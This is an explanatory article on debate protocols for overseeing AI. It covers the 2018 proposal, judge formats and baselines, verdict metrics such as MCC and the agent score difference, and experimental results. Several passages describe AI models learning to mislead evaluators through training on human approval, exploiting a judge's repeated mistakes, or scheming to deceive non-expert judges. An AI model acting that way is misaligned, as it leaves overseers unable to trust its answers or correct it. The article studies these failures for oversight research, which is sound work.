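# Debate protocols for overseeing AI: opposed roles, role rotation and confirmation bias

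## What a debate protocol is and what it is meant to add to a single judge

In a debate protocol, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who decides which of them is right. The judge may be a person or an AI model. In the cases that matter most, the judge is weaker than the debaters, meaning it knows less or reasons less well about the question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to keep AI systems honest once people can no longer check their work directly.

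Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods that let a weaker overseer reliably check or train a more capable AI system. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes debate alongside critique, in which a model lists possible flaws in a solution, and prover-verifier games, in which a strong model must write solutions that a weak one can check. In debate, two strong systems usually have opposed interests in the verdict.

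### The oversight problem

Developers train language models partly by having a person, or a model standing in for one, grade outputs, and then making highly graded outputs more likely. When the graders are people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training works only as far as the grader can tell good work from bad.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how that can fail. A function should return True when any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. A language model writes a one-line test asserting that if the function returns True, the list must contain two unequal elements whose difference is below the threshold. The test looks right, but it checks nothing when the function returns False, and it requires the two elements to have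 different values when they only need different positions. It therefore reports an error when the function correctly returns True for the list [2.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.5.

Kaufman and colleagues showed each of 86 Python programmers ten tests of this kind, half of which were incorrect. The programmers judged 74% of the correct tests accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both. Written explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations led to lower accuracy than good ones, and they raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25.

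These were short functions that most of the participants could probably have written. An autonomous AI agent produces far more output, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that even an expert would find it very hard to judge in full. Irving and colleagues consider a still harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the reviewer has never seen.

### Why a lone judge may approve a persuasive error

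A judge who misses half of the errors is more of a worry when a model is trained on the judge's approval, because the misses are then not random. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimising work for human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes a hundred kinds of mistake and its graders notice ninety of them. Training on their grades will tend to remove the ninety and leave the other ten, and if one of the ten makes an answer look better, training will encourage it.

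*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI research from 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist a strong incentive to be lazy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides experimental evidence for the effect. On reading-comprehension and programming questions, training on human feedback raised evaluators' approval out of proportion to any gain in correctness.

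Letting the judge question an AI adviser helps only to a limited extent, because the adviser argues for its own answer and the judge must think of any objections unaided. This is hard for a judge who knows less than the adviser, and harder still for one already inclined to believe the answer (confirmation bias). Sam Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes an experiment with human debaters in which transcripts with two opposed debaters were only 68% as long as those with a single adviser. Judges facing one adviser had to ask many more questions to avoid missing something important.

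A second debater, about as capable as the first, takes over the search for objections from the judge, who still has to weigh them. This debater wins by finding a fault that the judge can recognise.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by asking how hard different tasks are to supervise. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. For others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. For harder tasks, the judge needs someone to point out flaws, then someone to point out flaws in the alleged flaws, and so on, with debate as the limit of this series.

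In the debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, though both may give the same one. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

The main analogy for debate is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by a top Go program is good. But if a second copy of the program replies with its best countermove, and the two finish the game, the novice can count the score. One game follows a single path through a huge tree of possible games, but if both players are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree. A debate about a long proof works the same way. Alice names the first lemma she says is wrong, and Bob replies that it follows from an earlier theorem.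 They narrow the dispute until only one inference is left, which the judge may be able to check without understanding the subject.

Complexity theory gives a more exact version. Let $H$ be a judge capable only of modest (polynomial-time) computation.

- If $H$ answers a question $q$ alone, it can settle the problems in the class P.
- If one agent supplies evidence $x$ for $H$ to check, the problems within reach have the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which is the class NP.
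- If an opponent may answer with any $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. Alice wins only if some $x$ survives every possible reply.

Debaters who play optimally over polynomially many alternating turns can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time.

Counting primes shows how this can happen. Alice states how many primes there are below $2^n$ and how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. She splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after about $n$ rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract some counts and test one number for primality, whereas counting all the primes directly would mean examining exponentially many numbers.

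Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. The theorem assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that it remains unclear whether debate works when computation is limited. The proposal also needs a truth advantage, meaning that a lie must be harder to defend than to refute.

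Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the paper's one machine experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. Two players then chose the pixels instead, one arguing for the true digit and the other committed in advance to a false one, and the judge favored the honest player's digit on 88.9% of images. The players chose their pixels using a search with full access to the judge, so the 88.9% reflects nearly ideal play in a very small game.

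### One debate from question to reward

In an invented debate about the faulty test from the code-review example, the question is whether the test accepts every correct output of the function. Alice answers yes and Bob answers no.

Alice speaks first and explains that the test searches all pairs of numbers for a small difference, skipping equal pairs so that no number is compared with itself. Her account is plausible, and a judge who heard only Alice might well accept it. Bob replies that the test also skips equal numbers at different positions in the list. He offers the list [2.0, 2.0] with a threshold of 0.5, on which the function should return True and the test will fail. Alice answers that repeated numbers are an odd input that the function's description isn't meant to cover. Bob points out that the description applies to any two numbers in the list and makes no exception for equal ones.

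The judge now has to work through only one list with two entries, instead of deciding whether the line holds for every possible input. If the judge ends up 90% confident that Bob is right, a win-or-lose rule gives Bob the whole reward, while a rule based on confidence might give him 0.9 and Alice 0.1. If this is a training run, the update makes Bob's kind of argument more likely and Alice's less likely, including her initial choice to vouch for the test.

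### The main formats and the baselines

In one family of formats, two debaters defend rival answers. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska, her original answer.

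In the other family of protocols, a proposer defends a single answer and a critic examines it. In the version used in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is $1-r$, so six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25. A longer variant adds a rebuttal by Alice. The critic does not have to oppose the proposer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic decides whether to agree or disagree with the proposer, and both can win.

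Turns can be sequential or simultaneous. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument from the same round and has the last word. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the arguments from earlier rounds. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between the two. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, still chose simultaneous turns, citing earlier evidence that sequential turns can bias a judge towards the second speaker. They also used an order swap, showing the same arguments with the speaking positions exchanged.

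Formats also differ in who picks the sides. In an assigned debate the experimenter picks, so one debater may have to defend an answer it would reject. In an open debate a debater chooses. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one debater, the protagonist, chose an answer and the antagonist defended the other. The 2018 game was more open, since both agents could choose and could even agree. Irving and colleagues considered this a safety feature because no agent is rewarded for defending a falsehood it was told to defend.

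To find out what a debate adds, researchers compare it with simpler arrangements.

- **Consultancy** has a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, usually the right one half of the time, while the judge asks questions. It imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which the grader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.
- **Open consultancy** lets the adviser argue for the answer it chose itself, which is closer to how people consult AI models.
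- **Direct answering** gives the judge no help from a stronger model.

How much a debate appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues concede that ordinary consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half of the time. Open consultancy is the fairer test of what a critic contributes, and Elasky and colleagues use it as their main comparison. Some experiments also give the debaters a source text that the judge cannot read. In the direct-answering baseline, the judge then answers without the text, so a debate can help simply by passing on quotations.

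### Red and blue

The colours come from military and security exercises. In the Pentagon's war games of the 1960s, Blue was customarily the friendly side and Red the enemy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the security meanings in its glossary. Under *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. Under *blue team*, the defenders protect the organisation's systems by rules that a neutral group monitors. That group, defined under *White Team*, referees the exercise and acts as its judge, and is the nearest counterpart to the judge in a debate.

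Here the blue side is whichever debater defends the answer under review, and the red side is whichever attacks it. Debate papers seldom use these colours and mostly call the two sides debater A and debater B, Alice and Bob, or proposer and critic.

| Format | Blue side | Red side | Who sets the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and opposed critic (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) | Alice, who writes the solution | Bob, who writes the critique | The rules of the game |
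| Proposer and free critic (Elasky and colleagues) | Proposer | Critic, but only if it disagrees | The critic |
| Open debate (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) | Protagonist | Antagonist | The protagonist |
| Assigned debate over rival answers (Carro and colleagues) | None by design | None by design | The experimenter |
| Consultancy | The adviser | Nobody | The experimenter |

In a symmetric debate over two rival answers, each debater builds a case and attacks the other's, so neither is the attacker by design. Barnes and colleagues wanted this symmetry because they had noticed that a dishonest debater who set the framework for a question could reduce the honest one to criticising that framework. They also worried that attacking, or speaking first or last, might give a debater an advantage. Under their rules, both debaters therefore move at the same time, make a constructive argument and may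 object to the other's. The colours fit such a debate only if one of the two answers is already under review, for example because a model has proposed it to a user.

### Judged debate and group discussion

Much of the literature on "multi-agent debate" is about getting a better answer from a group of AI models, which doesn't require a weaker overseer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies in which several models work on the same task, exchange arguments over a number of rounds and revise their answers. Voting usually settles the result.

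The boundary is blurred, because some of these systems do appoint a judge, and Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of the term. The difference still matters in practice. If most of the models in a group share a mistake, a vote will confirm it. In a judged debate, a judge outside the argument decides, so the result depends on what that judge can recognise. A model that changes its mind during a discussion may be doing what the designers hoped for, but in a judged debate a concession can lose the game, as it did for the debater who switched from Alaska to Hawaii.

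*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol that lies between the two. A weaker judge still rules on the dispute, but at each turn the advisers may keep their own view or adopt the other's.

### Checking an answer and training a model

One use of a debate's verdict is to check a particular answer when somebody needs it and will rely on the verdict. For this use, it can help to let the judge withhold a decision. In the research that Bowman describes, a judge may leave the odds at 50-50 when neither side has made a complete case, and the researchers accept many unresolved debates as long as the resolved ones are decided correctly.

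The other purpose, which Irving and colleagues mainly had in mind, is training. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards, and over many debates the model should learn to give answers that survive attack. The trained model can then state its answer without a debate, though it could still run one to strengthen the answer.

When a judge's verdicts are used to train a model, a single wrong verdict does little harm, but the model can learn to exploit a mistake that the judge makes repeatedly. Approving a wrong answer is also worse than rejecting a right one, as Elasky and colleagues point out, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Many debate experiments don't train models. They prompt existing models to argue and then measure the judge's accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues describe as a proxy for how useful the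 protocol would be as a training signal.

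## How the quality of a verdict is measured

Most debate experiments report accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that match the truth. Two judges can have the same accuracy even if one catches most of a model's errors and the other catches none.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. Judge A accepts every answer, so its verdict is correct for the 75 right ones. Judge B accepts 60 of the 75 right answers and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, so its verdict is also correct for 75 answers. Both judges are 75% accurate, but A catches none of the errors and B catches 60% of them.

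Splitting the verdicts into four groups shows the difference. A true positive (TP) is a right answer the judge accepts, and a true negative (TN) is a wrong answer the judge rejects. A false positive (FP), or false acceptance, is a wrong answer the judge accepts. A false negative (FN), or false rejection, is a right answer the judge rejects. B has 60 true positives, 15 true negatives, 10 false acceptances and 15 false rejections.

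The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FN \cdot FP}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(FP+TN)(TP+FP)(FN+TN)}}$$

It runs from −1 for a judge who is always wrong to +1 for one who is always right, and tossing a coin earns 0 on average. For B it is

$$\frac{60 \cdot 15 - 15 \cdot 10}{\sqrt{75 \cdot 25 \cdot 70 \cdot 30}} = \frac{750}{1984} \approx 0.38.$$

A never rejects anything, so TN and FN are both zero and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) replace the zeros with a tiny number and let it approach zero. This gives A a coefficient of 0, the same score expected from flipping a coin.

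In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in the judge's MCC as the sign that the model is learning to exploit the judge. Accuracy would be a poor measure of this because the model's answers improve during training. If the share of correct answers rose from 65% to 75%, A's accuracy would rise by ten points even though A had not changed how it judged. If B's error rates stayed the same, its MCC would fall only from 0.40 to 0.38.

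### Balanced accuracy and macro-F1

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. For A it is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, and for B it is (80% + 60%)/2 = 70%. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, the proportion of answers that are right.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing AI judges by their balanced accuracy. Their argument starts from how a judge's approval rate reflects a model's accuracy. Judge B accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so when a model improves from 75% right to 85% right, B's approval rate rises only from 70% to 74%. The ten-point improvement shrinks to four because the gap between B's two acceptance rates is only 40 percentage points. Judge A approves everything, so its approval rate doesn't change. The gap between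 a judge's two acceptance rates is Youden's $J$, and balanced accuracy is $(J+1)/2$.

In one example, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. One finds 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while the other finds 47 and raises 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) because harmless responses are so common, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). The argument assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next, and a model trained against a judge may well change them.

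Elasky and colleagues use another measure, macro-F1. It averages two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

B's scores of 0.83 and 0.55 average 0.69, while A's scores of 0.86 and 0 average 0.43. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, and plain accuracy can give a high score to a judge who defaults to one verdict. Collot and colleagues object that macro-F1 still changes with the base rate. This matters little when comparing protocols on the same answers, as within each of Elasky and colleagues' model pairings, but it makes scores harder to compare across pairings.

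Balanced accuracy can also hide how often a judge's rejections are mistaken. Suppose the model gets 95 of 100 answers right and B's error rates don't change. B now rejects 22 answers, of which only three are wrong. Balanced accuracy is still 70%, but MCC drops to 0.21 because most of B's rejections are now mistakes. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer MCC partly because a high value requires most of the judge's acceptances and most of its rejections to be correct. They accept that MCC therefore depends on the particular set of answers being judged, and that no single number is as informative as the four counts.

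A single number doesn't show which kind of error a judge tends to make. A third judge, C, who accepts 60% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, has the same balanced accuracy as B. On the original 100 answers, C is only 65% accurate but accepts five wrong answers, compared with B's ten. If the verdicts are used as rewards in training, where false acceptance does more harm, C could be the better judge. AI judges also differ in this way. Among the judges that debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, two tended to accept too many wrong answers when they saw no arguments, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject too many right ones.

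### How half-right consultancy penalises deference

Now suppose there are 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. A still accepts everything and is 50% accurate. B accepts 40 of the right answers and rejects 30 of the wrong ones, so it is 70% accurate.

| Measure | A, 75% of answers right | B, 75% right | A, 50% right | B, 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of errors caught | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
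| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.38 | 0 (by convention) | 0.41 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

In the usual consultancy baseline, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%, however good the underlying model is. In a debate over two answers, the judge hears a case for each and has no single adviser to defer to. Deference therefore lowers the judge's score only in consultancy, which makes debate look better. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win for debate in this comparison mostly means that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half of the time.

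If the judges in a debate protocol are right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, the protocol would be 20 points more accurate than believing the model in a test where the model is right half the time. But if the model were right 75% of the time, believing it without a debate would be more accurate than using the protocol.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that an even split between right and wrong advice gives an experiment equal statistical power to study both. It also prevents judges who simply defer to the adviser from appearing skilled. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) corrects for uneven assignment by averaging each human judge's accuracy with correct advisers and with incorrect ones, which amounts to balanced accuracy.

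Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, have disagreed about which baseline to use. The post *Open consultancy* argues that researchers should let the adviser choose its answer and train it to be as convincing as possible, because this training will push even a scheming model towards the truth if the truth is easier to argue for. If it isn't, the post adds, ordinary consultancy, in which the adviser is assigned an answer, cannot beat chance either. One reply was that overseers would in practice concentrate on the cases where the model errs, which moves the base rate of correct answers back towards one half. Another was that non-expert judges may find a lone adviser's lies as convincing as the truth, and a scheming model free to choose its answer would then mislead them at every chance.

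I think the two designs answer different questions, and the dispute is partly about which one matters.

### Confidence and calibration

Many experiments ask the judge for a probability. A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) measures this with the expected calibration error, which sorts verdicts into ten-point bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. After debates between people, the error for final verdicts was 0.11, the lowest of any setting in the study. Judges in every setting were overconfident when they claimed 90% to 100% confidence. Below that level, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident with a single human adviser.

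A judge can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the 75-of-100 example, a judge who said "75%" about every answer would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the errors.

The Brier score partly addresses this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' scores improved from 0.272 before a debate to 0.231 after it, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with a consultant. The Brier score also depends on the base rate. The judge who always says "75%" scores 0.19 in the example, and would score worse if fewer of the answers were right.

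### The share of a gap recovered

Some studies report how far a method closes the gap between a baseline and an upper bound. In reading tasks with an information gap, the natural upper bound is the judge's accuracy with the full text. Kenton and colleagues included this measure in their 2024 experiments.

The 2026 training study applies the idea to the trained model's answers, with a model trained against an automatic answer checker as the upper bound. Peak accuracy was 72.63% with a lone AI judge, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with the checker. The share recovered is

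$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} \approx 45\%.$$

This 45% corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points. The share is also sensitive to the upper bound, which here came from a single training run. If the true bound were 75.85%, the lower end of Kenton and colleagues' interval for it, the same two points would be about 66% of the gap.

### The agent score difference

The most important requirement for a protocol used in training is that it make honesty the winning strategy, and a judge can be accurate even when the protocol fails to do this. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would be more than 90% accurate. But the protocol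 provides no oversight, because the judge would also believe a lie.

Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), compares two runs on the same question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer probability $p_\top$. In the other it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer probability $p_\bot$. Then

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

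If the judge believes the AI with probability 0.8 when it is honest and 0.6 when it lies, ASD is the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities, about 0.29, so the AI scores higher by being honest. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and ASD is 0. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because the judge hears different arguments in the two runs. They do add up to 1 in a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, because the judge reads the same transcript either way. In that format, ASD measures only how strongly the judge believes the truth.

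Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by an AI. Logarithms can produce infinite values, so the team replaced them with Brier scores, which give a maximum of 2.

| Protocol | What the judge has to go on | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | Arguments for both answers | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct answering | The question alone | 1.24 |
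| "Propaganda" | One argument for one answer, as a stand-in for RLHF | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | One adviser, whom the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, though its lead over direct answering was modest. The judge answering without help gave the true answer an average probability of 81%, compared with about 86% after the best version of debate. Neither the number of turns nor the choice between sequential and simultaneous turns made a significant difference.

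The low score for consultancy is harder to interpret. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. But they also told consultants that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. The prompt for the other protocols did not include this instruction, and that difference may explain some of the gap in scores.

The paper also tested whether ASD rises as the AI becomes more persuasive, which would be a good sign for overseeing stronger models. ASD did rise for debate and for the single argument, but it showed no clear trend for consultancy.

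These experiments were small, with one weak judge model (GPT-4o mini) and five debater set-ups. Larger models, some with a calculator, stood in for an AI far more capable than its overseer. The models lied only because the researchers told them to, and a model that deceives without being told to may do it differently.

### What a fair test must report

A reader can work out most of these measures from three numbers: the share $s$ of right answers that the judge accepts, the share $t$ of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the base rate $b$. The first two give the direction of the errors. The judge's accuracy is $bs + (1-b)t$, while simply believing the model gives an accuracy of $b$. The judge therefore beats deference only if

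$$(1-b)\,t > b\,(1-s),$$

meaning that the judge catches more wrong answers than it throws out right ones. For B, the two sides are equal when the model is right exactly 75% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues, whose own study used a model with that success rate, call for testing oversight protocols against deference. Deference becomes harder to beat as models improve. With a model that is right 90% of the time, B catches six of the ten errors in every hundred answers but rejects 18 right answers, for an accuracy of 78%, compared with 90% for approving every answer. B's verdicts are then worth having only if approving a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

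## Does debate beat a single adviser or an unaided judge?

Debate usually beats a single adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The results are mixed against a judge working alone or an adviser who picks its own answer. Much depends on whether the debaters know something the judge cannot look up.

### Early experiments on reading

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked 194 crowdworkers questions about stories of around 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Each question had two possible answers, and the workers had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it. For some questions they also saw extracts that hired writers had chosen to support each answer, and for others they saw the extracts and a short argument for each answer. The extracts made the workers more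 accurate, but the arguments did not help further, and the workers were most accurate with the extracts and no arguments.

A debate with one argument per side contains no rebuttals, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counter-argument to each side. The judges were the 16 best from a pilot and had five minutes per judgment. With extracts alone, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The small disadvantage in wrong answers disappeared when the pay strongly favoured abstaining if unsure.

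Unlike these judges, who could look at the story briefly, the judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* could read only the passages the debaters quoted. After debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% after consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors with a human consultant arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. Debate did not show this advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

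*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also found an advantage with AI debaters, again for judges who could not read the story. AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered without help. But the unaided judges saw no quotations from the story, and extracts alone had helped the crowdworkers in 2022.

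### Nine sets of questions, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the benefit depends on the hidden text, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three datasets, only the debaters could read a source article. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debater and adviser, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

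Debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time, on every type of task. When the article was hidden, debate also beat judges answering alone, except with Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. All four judges did better when they could read the article themselves than when they relied on the evidence debaters selected.

On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did significantly better as a judge with a debate than when answering directly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better answering directly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and so needed them less. They regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, and conclude that debate has a small benefit or none when nothing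 is hidden. They also suggest that the comparison may be unfair to debate, because developers tune models to answer questions but seldom to judge arguments.

For the open formats, Kenton and colleagues reused the assigned conversations in which the adviser, or the debater they called the protagonist, was defending the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges believed a wrong adviser about as readily as a right one. In open debate, they caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. On questions with a hidden article, open consultancy gave higher accuracy overall, because it is hard to do better than deferring to an adviser who is right 88% of the time.

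### A critic for problems the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it and explains why. The two then exchange two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct.

They compared this full debate with three shorter or one-sided formats. In the opening-only debate, the judge sees the solution and the critic's first message. In open consultancy, it sees the solution and the proposer's defence of it. In the answer-only format, it sees only the solution. Even then, the judge has more help than in direct answering, because a stronger model has already solved the problem. The judges read the same solutions in almost every comparison, so the differences come from the accompanying arguments.

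The code tasks were 976 programming-contest problems, with hidden tests that checked whether a program was correct. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

| Task | Debater / judge | Problems each can solve alone | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer only | Gain from consultancy to debate |
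|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 0.86 | 0.66 | +0.14 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.72 | +0.14 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 0.74 | 0.62 | +0.16 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

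The critic's scores in the table follow from the shares of right and wrong critic decisions that the paper reports.

Debate helped in the top three pairings, where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It made no significant difference in the bottom two, where the critic was no better than the judge at this. The gap in problem-solving ability does not predict where debate helps. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and gained a lot, while the small Qwen3-4B was much closer to its debater and gained nothing. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairings that gained nothing. A critic's skill at checking therefore helps only to the extent that it exceeds the judge's.

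Most of the judges' errors were false acceptances, which made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of pairing and format. In the three pairings that benefited, switching from consultancy to debate reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points, as a share of all questions, and hardly changed false rejections.

When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of the puzzle answers and wrongly accepted 16.0%. Adding the proposer's defence cut false rejections to 2.5% but raised false acceptances to 27.7%, because an explanation makes a rule easier to believe whether or not it is right. When a critic took part, false rejections fell to 0.8% and false acceptances to 18.5%.

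Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. This matches what Kenton and colleagues found when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. An overseer who only wants to check an answer could ask for a single critique and skip the rebuttals. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, where a critic who expects a reply may write more carefully.

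### Checking the critic or believing it

Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must check the critic's objection. They illustrate it with a program meant to build a tree of $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program accepted any total of $n$ or more (up to a maximum). The Qwen3.5-35B judge traced the sample inputs, found no problem and approved it. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. With three nodes, the minimum is 5, but the program accepted totals of 3 and 4. The judge worked this out for itself, tried a case that neither debater had run and rejected the program.

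The gpt-oss-20B judge handled a similar objection differently. The critic named an input, 0, for which the program printed 4 instead of the correct 1. The judge wrote a table of results that gave the program a special rule for 0, which it did not have. The judge then dismissed the objection and approved the program with 99% confidence.

A review of transcripts found this difference more generally. In the three successful pairings, judges had done some checking of their own in at least 91% of the debates they judged correctly. The gpt-oss judge had done so for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for only 16% to 31% with one. Only one AI model, Claude Opus, reviewed the transcripts, and no person checked its labels, so the large drop is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

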